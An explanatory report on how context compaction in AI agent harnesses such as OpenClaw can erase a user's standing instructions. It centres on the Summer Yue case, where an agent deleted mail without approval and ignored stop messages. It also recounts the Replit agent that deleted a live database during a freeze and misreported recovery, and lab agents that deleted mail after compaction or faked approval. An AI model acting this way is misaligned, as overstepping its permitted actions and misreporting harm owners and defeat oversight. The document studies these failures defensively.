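# When an AI agent's success on small trials does not carry over to full-scale delegation

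## How personal agents are tried out, and what happens when their context fills up

People often try an AI agent on a test inbox or toy account, see it behave well, and then give it their real, much larger data. Sometimes the agent then breaks an instruction it had followed in the trial. The best-known example is the inbox deletion that Summer Yue reported in February 2026.

An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, which let it act as well as answer. With an email tool, for example, it can read, reply to or delete messages. The model itself only turns text into text. To delete a message, it writes a structured request that names the tool and the message. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes this as two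 nested loops. The outer loop waits for the user. The inner loop calls the model and runs the tools it requests, until the model replies without requesting another. One short message from the user, such as "tidy up my inbox", can set off dozens of inner rounds, and every round makes the text longer.

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent. Its owner installs it on a computer and messages it through chat apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram. According to OpenClaw's *Agent runtime*, each agent works in one folder, its workspace, and has tools for reading and writing files and running commands. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide by the research group Bau Lab to the agents it runs, lists wake-ups about every 30 minutes and scheduled tasks alongside ordinary replies. Because the agent also works unprompted, a session can grow while nobody is typing.

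Models read text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, and each model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take in at one step. A window of 200,000 tokens holds about 150,000 words. Most of Anthropic's recent Claude models now offer one million tokens. The owner's messages take up only a little of the window. OpenClaw's *Context* counts everything the model receives: the system prompt (instructions that the harness places at the start of every call), the conversation, the tool requests and their results, attachments, and any earlier summaries. In an inbox job, the tool results take up the most space because they contain the emails.

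### Compaction, step by step

When the window is nearly full, the harness shortens the older part of the session. This is compaction. Let H be the length of the history in tokens, W the size of the window, and α a fraction that the harness's designers choose. The harness compacts when

H ≥ αW.

Below that line it sends the model the whole history. Once the history reaches the line, the following happens:

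1. The harness sends the history to a model, usually the one doing the job, and requests a summary of the work so far.
2. The summary replaces the history. Many harnesses keep the last few messages word for word.
3. The agent continues from the summary. The history grows again from this lower base, and at the next crossing the harness summarises the summary along with everything newer.

Compaction usually starts when the context window is 90–95% full, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. Inspect, the model-testing software from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), uses 90% by default. Some designers have a reason to set the threshold lower, since models reason less well over very long inputs even when the inputs fit.

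The model writes the summary before the next request arrives, without knowing what the rest of the job will need. Suppose the owner began by typing "don't act until I tell you to". This is a standing constraint, an instruction that limits how a task is done and stays in force. It takes up about ten tokens, and by the time compaction begins, it may sit among 160,000 tokens of newsletters and receipts. A good summary will still repeat it, but the summary's format may not help. According to Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, the summary in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, covers the user's requests and intent, technical concepts, files, errors, pending tasks and current work. A limit on how to work could go under "requests and intent", but it has no heading of its own.

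If the summary omits the constraint, the model no longer receives it, even though the full transcript usually stays on disk. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate what going back to the transcript would involve for a session with 800,000 tokens of history. At the rates and speed of Claude Fable 5, making a fresh 100,000-token summary for a single query would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes. Harnesses therefore carry the summary forward, and the omission lasts because each later compaction can only work with what the earlier ones left.

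Retention (whether the summary still contains the constraint) and compliance (whether the agent later obeys it) are separate. An agent whose summary has lost the constraint may still delete nothing because the summary describes the job as a review. But when *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) re-created the inbox job, agents deleted email without approval in 30% of sessions after compaction.

### Where an instruction can live

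Whether compaction can remove an instruction depends on where the owner put it.

| Where the instruction is | How it takes effect | What compaction can do to it |
|---|---|---|
| A chat message | It is part of the history | Remove it, unless the summary repeats it or the message is recent enough to stay whole |
| A file the agent reads during the job | Its text enters the history as a tool result | Remove the text; the file stays on disk and returns only if the agent reads it again |
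| A file the harness loads by itself | The harness copies it into the prompt | Nothing, provided that the harness loads it again and the file fits the size limit |
| The system message | It stands at the head of every call | Nothing |
| A permission on the tool | The harness or the mail service refuses the action | Nothing, because the limit does not depend on the model reading it |

Claude Code has an example of almost every row. By Anthropic's account, compaction leaves the system prompt unchanged, and the harness reloads the project's main instruction file from disk. Rules tied to particular folders disappear until the agent next accesses a matching file. Hooks, which are small programs that the harness runs at fixed moments, don't depend on the context.

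Chat is the most natural place for a user to give an agent instructions, but it is also where they are most easily lost. Salle and colleagues point out that an agent can recover much of what compaction discards by rereading its own files, but it cannot recover a rule that the user only typed into the conversation. Anyone judging the agent by its results may not notice the loss, because the agent can keep working competently and keep every file in order without the rule.

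Putting an instruction in a file or system message can ensure that the model receives it, but the model may still not follow it. Only a limit on the agent's permissions works regardless of what the model does. If the agent has no permission to delete mail, it can't delete any, even if the summary left out the instruction not to.

### OpenClaw's arrangement

OpenClaw's *Compaction* explains that OpenClaw compacts context by default, by summarizing older turns while keeping recent messages intact and the full history on disk. Ordinary compaction is silent unless the owner changes a setting, so an owner watching the chat may see no sign that the agent is now working from a summary.

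OpenClaw summarises older history when the context comes within a fixed margin of the window's limit. *Compaction behavior and settings* gives the default margin as 20,000 tokens, or a quarter of the window if the window is smaller than 80,000 tokens. When the older history is too long to summarise in one request, the summarising model gets a sample that includes older user messages as well as the newest and oldest material. Including those messages favours the owner's instructions over bulk email. In one mode, the harness also audits the summary for structure, unanswered requests and exact identifiers such as file names, but it has no separate check for standing constraints. If the summary still fails after the permitted retries, the harness uses the best attempt and warns the owner that older details may be missing.

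Outside the conversation, OpenClaw's memory consists of plain text files in the workspace. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* sets out four kinds:

- USER.md holds the owner's stable preferences, written as directives, and loads at the start of a session.
- MEMORY.md holds lasting facts and decisions, and also loads at the start of a session.
- Daily notes, one or more files per date, hold running observations. The plain notes for today and yesterday load when the owner starts a fresh session with a command. The harness does not put daily notes into the prompt on every turn.
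- DREAMS.md is a diary for human review. It records a background process that promotes some of the material in the daily notes to MEMORY.md.

A separate file, AGENTS.md, holds operating instructions. The harness puts it in the system prompt, which it rebuilds for each run, so a rule there is much safer than one in the chat. But the harness cuts any such file at 12,000 characters by default, so a rule near the end of a long file may never reach the model. The harness can repeat chosen sections of AGENTS.md directly after a compaction, but only if the owner switches this on. The command `/context list` shows which files the harness loaded and whether it cut them, which is a better check than asking the agent whether it remembers.

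OpenClaw's designers clearly expected compaction to lose information, because they added a turn just before it for saving notes. According to OpenClaw's *Silent turns and the memory flush*, when the session comes within 4,000 tokens of the compaction threshold, the harness instructs the model to write anything important to disk. The owner doesn't see this turn, which happens once per compaction cycle and is on by default.

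Prompting the model to save notes before compaction gives a standing constraint only limited protection. The model has to recognise the constraint as important, which is the same judgement that the summary requires. Even then, the built-in version can write only to the daily note, which does not load again in the middle of a session. The constraint is then safe on disk, but the agent carries on without it unless a memory search or an automatic recall brings it back, and a model that no longer sees an instruction has little to prompt a search for it. The harness also skips the turn in some setups, including periodic wake-ups and any session whose workspace is read-only, and compaction goes ahead whether or not the notes were saved. An earlier version of the OpenClaw memory page overstated the protection by assuring owners that important unsaved facts "are saved automatically before the summary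 happens", when the harness only prompts the model to save them.

According to OpenClaw, "Memory can preserve approval context, but it does not enforce policy." It recommends that any note about permission also record what would unlock the action and what the agent should avoid until then. For hard limits, it recommends approval settings and sandboxing (running the agent in a closed-off environment). AGENTS.md does not enforce policy either. Its tools section gives guidance on how to use tools, while a separate tool policy determines which ones the agent has.

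### A small inbox and a large one

Some arithmetic shows why a trial can miss all of this. The assumptions, chosen for round numbers, are that each email adds 500 tokens to the history, the agent reads every email in full within one session, and the harness compacts the history when it reaches 80% of the context window.

At 500 tokens per message, a test inbox of 40 messages takes 20,000 tokens, while a real inbox of 5,000 takes 2.5 million. With a 200,000-token window, the harness compacts the history when it reaches 160,000 tokens, after 320 messages. With a one-million-token window, it does so at 800,000 tokens, after 1,600 messages. The trial reaches only an eighth of the first threshold and a fortieth of the second. It therefore never triggers compaction, the step at which the instruction can be lost, even if the owner repeats it many times in fresh sessions.

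The real job triggers compaction many times. If each compaction leaves 40,000 tokens of summary and recent messages, the agent compacts 20 times over the 5,000 messages with the smaller window and three times with the larger one. A larger window makes the problem rarer, but it also delays the first compaction. By then the owner has seen well over a thousand emails handled without trouble and has probably stopped watching.

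Real figures will be higher or lower than these. The system prompt and tool definitions also take up about 17,600 tokens in a sample readout from OpenClaw, which would reduce the 320 messages to 285. OpenClaw's own threshold is 90% rather than 80%, or 180,000 tokens in a 200,000-token window. An agent will get through many more messages if it fetches only subject lines, and fewer if it opens long threads. The harness may also trim old tool results without summarising anything, which postpones compaction. But no plausible adjustment is large enough to close the 125-fold gap between the two inboxes.

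Triggering compaction by hand does not help much either. An OpenClaw owner can type `/compact` at the end of a trial, but by default that command keeps the latest 20,000 tokens word for word, which on these assumptions covers the entire test inbox. A trial using a model with a small context window would be more informative. For a window of 32,768 tokens, OpenClaw sets the compaction threshold at 24,576, which 40 emails plus the system prompt and tool definitions could easily exceed.

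### The other things that change

A real job can differ from a trial in the length of the run as well as the amount of data. An owner who leaves one session open for weeks, with a wake-up every half hour, may trigger compaction repeatedly even with a tiny inbox, while one who works through a large inbox in many short sessions may never trigger it. Length also affects supervision. The owner is usually at the screen during a ten-minute trial but may notice trouble late on a long run. By default, OpenClaw passes a new message to the model before the next tool call, but a tool that is already running continues.

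Owners often change an agent's permissions when they hand over the full job. Many careful people start with an agent that can read and suggest but not delete. This is sensible, but it means that during the trial the agent cannot make the error they fear most. The restriction can also change the harness. OpenClaw skips its note-saving turn in a read-only workspace, so the owner is testing a slightly different system from the one that will do the job.

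The stakes are also lower in a test inbox than in a real one. If an agent wrongly deletes a test message, it does no harm, and the owner may not notice because nobody was going to need the message. The agent might behave identically in both inboxes, and the owner would still learn of the mistake only in the real one.

In a trial, the owner has typically written or chosen all the text that the agent reads. A real inbox is full of text by strangers, which enters the same context window as the owner's instructions, so a sender can try to give the agent orders. Real recipients also act on what the agent sends them. A trial with a single trusted user does not test two of OpenClaw's safeguards against untrusted people and content. The setup guidance strongly recommends a list of who may contact the agent over WhatsApp, and the background process keeps material from untrusted sources out of long-term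 memory.

These changes tend to happen on the same day, when the owner connects the real account, which makes failures hard to diagnose. If an agent that behaved well on 40 messages misbehaves on 5,000, compaction is an obvious possible cause, but the agent may also have received its first hostile email or had permission to delete for the first time. Telling these causes apart takes either a detailed record of the session or an experiment that changes one thing at a time.

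## Reported cases: agents that worked in a trial and failed on real data

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, works on making AI systems do what people intend. In early 2026 she was running OpenClaw on a Mac mini and sending it instructions from her phone over WhatsApp. For weeks she tried it on what she called a "toy inbox" of unimportant mail, where the agent suggested what to archive or delete and waited for her approval. She came to trust it and then gave it access to her real inbox.

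A user asked her AI agent to "Check this inbox too and suggest what you would archive or delete," and added, "don't action until I tell you to." The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted her posts on his weblog and described her screenshots, which showed the agent running a series of commands. Several included comments, which are notes explaining what a command is for. One comment began "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" and made an exception for mail on the agent's "keep list". In another, the agent proposed to "nuke" all the remaining old mail. A third read "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

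Yue was watching this on her phone. At 6:00 PM she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02, and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, so she ran to the Mac mini, in her words "like I was defusing a bomb", and killed all the processes on it.

Afterwards Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction. "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," it replied, according to the Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. It wrote that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails" without showing her a plan, and that it had saved a permanent rule to its memory to show the plan, get explicit approval, and then execute. On X, somebody asked Yue whether she had been testing the agent's guardrails or had made a rookie mistake. "Rookie mistake tbh," she answered, according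 to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, adding that "real inboxes hit different." Weeks of success on the toy inbox had made her overconfident.

### What Yue documented and what she inferred

Yue's screenshots are good evidence that the agent deleted mail without approval and kept going after she objected. The exact wording of the rule comes from her own post, but the agent's reply supports her claim that she had set such a rule.

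Her explanation of the cause is less well supported. She wrote that "my real inbox was too huge and triggered compaction" and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. This is plausible, because the instruction was a chat message, which compaction can remove, and the agent's behaviour changed when the inbox got bigger. But it is still an inference, because OpenClaw doesn't announce ordinary compaction by default and she doesn't explain in the quoted posts how she knew it had happened.

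The Mac mini probably held the evidence that would settle the question, because OpenClaw keeps a session's full history on disk, including any summary that compaction produced. Reading that summary would have shown whether it included the constraint. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile*, a reconstruction from public sources, found no session log, no full prompt transcript and no post-mortem from OpenClaw's developers. None seems to have come out since.

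Several outlets nevertheless reported compaction as the established cause. Emre Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, wrote that compaction had removed the instruction, and The Daily Star reported the same. Both pointed to OpenClaw's documentation and other users' complaints about lost context. That material makes it credible that OpenClaw could lose an instruction this way, but it doesn't show whether this happened in Yue's session.

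The agent's reply, "Yes, I remember," is very weak evidence for or against Yue's explanation that compaction erased the rule, though Gizmodo's *Meta Exec Learns the Hard Way* highlighted it. Yue's question restated the rule in full, so the rule was in the model's context when it generated the answer. A model will readily agree that it remembers something the user has just told it, so the reply would probably have been much the same whether or not the summary had kept the rule.

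The amount she lost is also uncertain. Gizmodo reported that the agent deleted her "entire inbox", as did Sharon Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*. That is probably an exaggeration, because the most drastic command in the screenshots spared recent mail and the keep list. Windows Central reported that "hundreds" of emails were deleted, and Çıtak reported more than 200. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the agent merely "attempted" to delete emails. The only quantity quoted from Yue's thread is the "hundreds" in the agent's apology, which covers archived emails as well as trashed ones. Archived emails only leave the inbox, and Gmail normally keeps trashed ones for 30 days, so she may have been able to recover most of them. Her quoted posts don't mention whether she did.

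### Other explanations for the deletions

Yue had a doubt of her own. OpenClaw's workspace files can contain general directions on how to behave, and another user on X suggested that hers had encouraged the agent to be proactive. She replied that she had already gone through the files and deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find. "Maybe I missed something," she added, and said that she hadn't worked this part out yet. (CoClaw has this the wrong way round, with Yue encouraging the agent to be proactive.)

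A leftover line like this would fit well with compaction, which would remove "don't action until I tell you to" from the chat but leave "be proactive" in a workspace file. The agent would then have had an instruction to act but none to wait. Without compaction, the leftover line explains less, because the same files were presumably there for at least part of the trial, when the agent waited for approval. Another possibility is that she made her edits after the trial, so the agent that opened the real inbox was set up slightly differently from the one she had tested.

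The clean-up of her other accounts may matter more than the coverage suggests. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old email from some accounts when she asked it to look at this one. Her wording ("this inbox too") and the commands for switching accounts support this. So the same session contained one job in which the agent was supposed to act and another in which it was only supposed to make suggestions. A summary of that session could easily describe both jobs as one clean-up of old mail. A model could also confuse the two jobs even with the whole conversation still in its context, in which case compaction would not have been the cause. The earlier work had also used up part of the context window, so the real inbox need not have been enormous to fill the rest.

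Tom's Hardware also reports the commenters' quickest objection, that Yue had given the rule only in the chat. This is true, but it is part of the compaction explanation rather than an alternative to it. Tom's Hardware calls the loss of the rule "borderline guaranteed", which is too strong, since a summary can repeat a rule.

Another possibility is that the agent was equally error-prone in the trial and on the real inbox. Shyamal Anadkat, formerly an applied AI engineer at OpenAI, told Goldman that a system with 95% accuracy on each step becomes chaotic over 20 steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all 20 right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. An agent with a small, constant tendency to ignore a constraint would usually get through a toy inbox and usually fail somewhere in a large one, which from the outside would look the same as what Yue experienced.

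Compaction is still the best single explanation for why the deletions started, mostly because it accounts for both the weeks when the agent worked well and the evening when it failed. The mixed jobs are almost as good an explanation, and the two could have combined to cause the deletions.

### Why the stop messages did not work

Between 6:01 and 6:03, Yue gave the agent three new orders to stop, but it carried on. Compaction is a poor explanation for this, because it works on the oldest part of a session and these were the newest messages. Whatever happened to her original instruction, something else must have gone wrong.

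OpenClaw's code explains much of why Yue's orders did not stop the agent. The harness checks incoming messages for an order to abort and, if it finds one, halts the run without involving the model. OpenClaw's code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the old check ignored case but accepted a message only if the whole of it was "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit", "interrupt" or the command `/stop`. "STOP OPENCLAW" and "Stop don't do anything" did not match, so the harness treated them as ordinary conversation. The single word "stop" would have worked, as commenters told Yue afterwards.

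The new version accepts both of those phrases, and the developers' tests include "STOP OPENCLAW" in capitals. The developers at first deliberately left out "do not do that", but it was included by the time the change reached users in version 2026.2.24, according to the release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). The version number corresponds to the day after Yue's post. Neither document mentions her, but that release would halt a run on any of her three orders, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The change is the closest thing to a response from the developers, and it deals only with stopping the agent.

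A message that doesn't match the list goes to the model as text, and stopping then depends on the model's response. OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, written some months after the incident, explains that such a message waits for any tool call already under way to finish. If "Keep looping until we clear everything old" was the label on a single command containing a loop, that command could have kept deleting for minutes while her messages waited.

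A long loop can't fully explain what happened, though. Frank Landymore reports in *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake* that new commands appeared after "Stop don't do anything". If that order is right, the model wrote at least one new command after Yue sent the message. The model may not have received it yet. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* lists settings under which the harness holds new messages until the current run is over, and Yue's installation may have worked that way in February. The public evidence also doesn't rule out that the model had her message and kept deleting, which would be a much worse failure.

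The comments in the agent's commands were labels on pieces of code, and nothing in them indicates that the model had read what Yue wrote. Landymore nevertheless presents them as dismissive replies to her.

### Owner, harness or model

People who discussed the incident disagreed about whether the fault lay with Yue, with OpenClaw or with the AI model.

Yue took the blame herself, and the case against her is better than the mockery she received online. She asked the agent for suggestions, which it could have made with only permission to read. Even without knowing about compaction, she could have seen that a mistake would do more harm in her real inbox, and that withholding permission to delete would prevent the worst one. She also went straight from a toy inbox to the whole of a real one. The Daily Star noted that Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, had already acknowledged that the tool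 was unfinished.

However, giving the agent read-only access to just one inbox might have taken some work. It was legitimately archiving mail in Yue's other accounts, and it chose the account by changing a setting in the command, so the same tool apparently served all of them. Yue was also a specialist who had run a trial for weeks. Fortune (2026) observed that the prompts she had used as guardrails in the pilot were inadequate for the full inbox, and that even someone in her position had trouble with "compaction effects". If a product is safe only for owners who are more careful than she was, few people can use it safely.

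An article on the technology site HackerNoon made the strongest case against the harness. It argued that OpenClaw relied on natural-language instructions for safety and kept them in the conversation history, the most volatile data in the system. On this view, a larger context window would only delay the problem. The article proposed putting the check on the tool, so that a destructive command can't run without a confirmation token, approval through a separate channel, or a credential that permits deletion. IMDA, Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, reached a similar practical conclusion in an advisory on OpenClaw, which told users they would need to add external controls, such as workflows that require explicit human approval before particular actions.

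In February 2026, OpenClaw had an approval system that could hold a command until the owner agreed. The notes for version 2026.2.24 list several repairs to it. The system evidently didn't hold these commands in Yue's session. It is unclear from her quoted posts whether she had switched approvals off, had never switched them on, or had allowed this kind of command.

One argument against the model is that nothing forced it to delete anything. Even if the summary left out the constraint, the model had only a vague job of tidying someone else's inbox, and it could have asked before acting. Instead it chose a bulk deletion, which it described in a comment as the "nuclear option". In most sessions of the laboratory re-creation, agents deleted nothing without approval even after compaction. The model usually writes the summary too, so if the constraint was lost there, the model had not treated it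 as important.

However, a model can only use the text it receives, and a session full of approved archiving is fairly strong evidence that the owner wants old mail gone. Yue's quoted posts don't name the model, so nobody can check whether other models would have done better with the same history.

The argument about the harness seems the most useful of these because it doesn't depend on knowing the cause. A check on the delete command would have stopped the agent whether compaction had removed the rule, a stray "be proactive" had overridden it, the model had confused two accounts, or this was bad luck. There is also evidence in the code for the failure of the stop messages, while no one has comparable evidence for the lost instruction. None of this excuses the owner, who could have restricted the agent's access before handing over the inbox.

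### Whether other cases follow the same pattern

Yue's story has become the standard example, and articles about it often list other agent disasters. For most of these, it helps to check whether a successful trial or quiet period came first and what changed afterwards. Few of these failures were due to size.

The nearest match comes from the software executive Will Larson, though it involved no disaster. *Building an internal agent* describes the agents he built for work inside his company, mostly on a model with a window of just over a million tokens. At first, when an agent ran out of room, the harness deleted older tool results until there was space. This crude method of compaction worked poorly, but the agents filled the window so rarely that it hardly mattered. Larson replaced it after more of the company's jobs began to involve large files. The new harness turns any message or tool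 result over 10,000 tokens into a file and shows the model only the first 1,000. When the context fills 80% of the window, the harness summarises the history and saves the old context as another file, so the agent can look up what the summary left out.

So a weak part of the harness did little harm until the jobs got bigger, which is the pattern this report describes. But unlike in Yue's case, the agent lost the material it had been reading, not the user's instructions. Larson's first method discarded tool results and kept the user's messages, so an instruction like Yue's would have survived. This crude method would have protected a standing constraint better than a polished summary that happened to omit it.

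The Daily Star mentions OpenClaw users who complained of losing days of context to silent compaction. Their complaints also concern session length, but the newspaper's brief description does not suggest that a trial came first.

Chris Boyd, a software engineer, started by using OpenClaw for something harmless, a daily news digest, according to Bloomberg. After he gave it access to his iMessage account, it began sending unsolicited messages, more than 500 of them, The Daily Star reports, citing Bloomberg. The trouble came when he gave the agent a new permission, and there is no sign that the amount of data had anything to do with it. He could have run the digest for a year without learning how the agent would behave once it could message his contacts.

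In 2025, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office, setting prices and ordering stock, in an experiment called Project Vend. The first version lost money, partly because staff talked it into discounts, and a later version did considerably better. The Wall Street Journal then put a Claude-run shop in its newsroom. Its columnist Joanna Stern reported that the agent was fairly strict at first. After the paper opened the chat channel to nearly 70 journalists, they persuaded the agent to give away its stock, and it ended more than $1,000 in the red. The goods and the job were much the same as before, but the customers now included reporters who spent hours trying to break it. Anthropic suggested that the accumulated conversations may have contributed by filling the agent's context window. If so, size played some part, but the number of customers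 and their intentions changed too, and no one has separated these effects.

Landymore mentions another case in which an agent acted on a stranger's request. An OpenAI researcher claims to have lost $450,000 when an OpenClaw agent with its own X account and cryptocurrency wallet gave all its tokens to someone who begged for them. Landymore describes no trial beforehand, so we can't tell from this case whether one would have misled the owner.

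The Replit case, which articles most often pair with Yue's, does not fit this pattern well. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent 12 days building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted the live database (not the company's code base, as Windows Central reports) during a freeze in which Lemkin had forbidden changes. It then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. But he had been complaining for days that the agent made things up and overrode his instructions, so he had no clean trial that could have misled him. He also did not move from test data to real data at a particular moment. The agent could reach the live database while he was still developing the application, and Replit responded by separating development from the live database.

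The most recent case, from August 2026, doesn't fit the pattern either, because the model changed in the middle of the task and the amount of data had no apparent role. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that the developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude Fable for a script to delete temporary files left by his agents. Fable proposed a check for agents still at work, and Guillemot told it that the resulting code was too complicated. Fable then began its own safety review. Anthropic's harness flagged the script as risky and switched the job to Claude Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8, which ran the test that destroyed his data folder and a week's work.

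A trial can itself put real data at risk. Guillemot's data disappeared during the safety test because the test had access to his real files. Yue used a toy inbox, which kept her real mail safe during the trial.

Yue's and Larson's are the only cases in which a larger job plausibly exposed a fault that smaller ones had hidden. In Boyd's case and the newsroom's, a good record was misleading for other reasons. An owner who attributes all of these failures to compaction will prepare for the wrong problem about half the time.

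### Many articles about one incident

Yue's case looks better established than it is because so many outlets covered it. Krebs on Security (2026), Fortune, Gizmodo and the rest all worked from the same thread and screenshots, so the dozen articles count as one observation. Some details also changed as writers repeated them. Çıtak writes that the agent recognised its error and stopped on its own, whereas Yue told the agent that she couldn't stop it until she had killed the processes. CoClaw dates her post to 20 February, but the post is dated 23 February.

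Incident databases have the same problems. The AI Incident Database created its entry on 18 June, almost four months after the event, and cites only one article, from Business Insider. The summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* is labelled "AI generated", and the OECD's monitor relies on news reports. Counts of entries in these databases therefore mostly reflect what journalists found interesting. They found this incident interesting because of Yue's job, and if it had happened to an accountant, it might have led to a complaint on a support forum instead.

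Yue's case shows that an agent can respect a standing constraint for weeks in a trial and then break it when the owner hands over real data. A single well-documented case is enough to show that this can happen, so a few good weeks on a test account don't rule it out.

Reported cases can't show how often agents that worked in a trial fail on real data. Nobody knows how many owners have moved an agent from a toy inbox to a real one, and those for whom it went well had no reason to post about it. Failures are undercounted too, because an owner may never notice that an agent wrongly archived a dozen messages out of 5,000. The unreported successes and unnoticed failures would bias an estimate in opposite directions, and there is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

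This case also can't show why the agent failed. When Yue connected her real inbox, she changed the amount of mail, its value and perhaps the agent's configuration, all in a session already busy with other accounts. Her explanation may well be right, but testing it would require running the same inbox job many times, with and without compaction, and reading what the summaries kept.

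## Experiments on compaction: which instructions are lost and what agents then do

*Lost in Context Compaction* comes close to the test Yue's explanation needs. It repeated one inbox job many times and checked what the summaries kept. The agent used gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI released in 2025 for anyone to download. The inbox held 460 emails, most from the archive of the collapsed energy company Enron. The user asked the agent to go through all of them and suggest what to delete, and added "don't act until I tell you to". The delete tool worked and had no approval step. Whenever the agent paused, a script told it to keep going but never approved a deletion.

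The emails came to about 157,000 tokens, and the harness compacted the history when it reached 100,000, partway through the inbox. The researchers ran the agent to that point 20 times and saved the summary from each run. They then continued from each summary five times, with a different neutral phrase each time ("Continue.", "Go on."), for a total of 100 sessions.

No agent deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards, agents deleted mail without approval in 30 of the 100 sessions. An owner who watched the agent handle the first couple of hundred emails would have seen nothing wrong.

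Agents deleted mail in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the rule (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%). The gap is large, but the evidence is weaker than 100 independent sessions would provide, because five sessions share each summary. Only five summaries kept the rule, and the 28 sessions with deletions could have come from as few as six of the 15 summaries that lost it.

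In 47 sessions, the rule was missing after compaction but the agent still deleted nothing. In two others, the agent deleted mail even though the rule was still there. Repeating the rule in the first message after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. One agent wrote itself a sentence that resembled approval and then deleted an email. Another asked for confirmation but called the delete tool in the same step, and went on to delete eight emails.

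The experiment used OpenClaw's summarising prompt, which comes from a coding agent called Pi. Under the heading "Constraints & Preferences", the prompt asks for any that the user mentioned. The model still omitted this constraint from 15 of 20 summaries, so giving constraints their own heading doesn't solve the problem.

### Which instructions survive

The inbox job tested only one rule, so the same researchers ran a broader test with 15 rules, such as one against sending emails on the user's behalf and one about using metric units. They put each rule in the first user message of long histories from tool-using agent sessions, research tasks and chats. They used GPT-5.4 to check whether each summary still contained the rule. A person labelled 50 of the summaries without seeing GPT-5.4's results, and the labels matched those results every time.

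| Model that wrote the summary | Prompt | Agent sessions | Research tasks | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | Anthropic's | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Anthropic's | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Anthropic's | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenClaw's | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Anthropic's | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | OpenClaw's | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

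The histories were about 100,000 tokens long, or 220,000 for GPT-5.4-mini. *Lost in Context Compaction* reports an average retention of 17%, but results varied widely between systems. The average includes two crude methods that write no summary and kept almost nothing. Without them, the four open-weight rows in the table average 9% and the two GPT-5.4-mini rows average 50%. The test is also harsh because the researchers stitched each chat together from about 128 separate conversations, so a summarising model could reasonably treat a rule from the first one as expired.

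Summaries kept a much smaller share of the rules when sessions were longer. In agent sessions of 10,000 tokens, the best summaries kept about 90% of the rules. For gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt, retention was 59% at 50,000 tokens and 36% at 100,000. The history grew tenfold while the summaries grew only from 533 tokens to 631, so a ten-token rule was one of many more details that had to fit in almost the same space.

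This weakens even a trial that uses a model with a small window to trigger compaction. If the harness compacts at around 25,000 tokens, the trial does test compaction, but at a length where most rules are probably kept.

The position of the rule mattered about as much. With the same model and prompt, retention in agent sessions was 36% for a rule in the first message, 57% for one in the middle and 80% for one in the last message before compaction. The researchers attribute this to late rules being closer to the request for a summary, which comes at the very end. Consistent with this explanation, halving the history raised retention by 23 points for early rules and by one point for late ones.

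Emphasis helped less. With Anthropic's prompt, opening the rule with "This is an important constraint:" raised gpt-oss-120b's retention from 9% to 22%, and adding that the rule applied for the rest of the session raised it to 24%. Repeating a rule also helped, mostly over the first ten repetitions, and the benefit levelled off at around 30, but few owners will repeat a rule even ten times. They usually state it once, in plain words, at the start of a long job, which is close to the worst case on all of these measures.

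Compaction also loses some kinds of instruction more often than others. Salle and colleagues took 44 real sessions between people and coding agents and extracted 269 constraints that the users had set before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them, far more than in the laboratory histories. It dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The "how to work" category includes pausing for the user's review, which is close to what Yue asked for. A second, stricter judging model counted 24.5% of all constraints as lost, with the same pattern across categories.

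*Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) found a similar pattern. After three rounds of compaction, 62% of factual knowledge survived, but only 36% of corrections to the way the model worked. Rules about process were also the worst retained of the five types in *Lost in Context Compaction*. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task but loses process rules, which it needs only to do the task correctly.

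### What repeated compaction does

Salle and colleagues tracked how many rules were lost over repeated compactions using ProgramBench, a set of tasks in which an agent must rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. The first message gives three rules against cheating: no copying the original, no internet access, and no submitting a thin wrapper around the original. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth, and 2.65 after the thirtieth.

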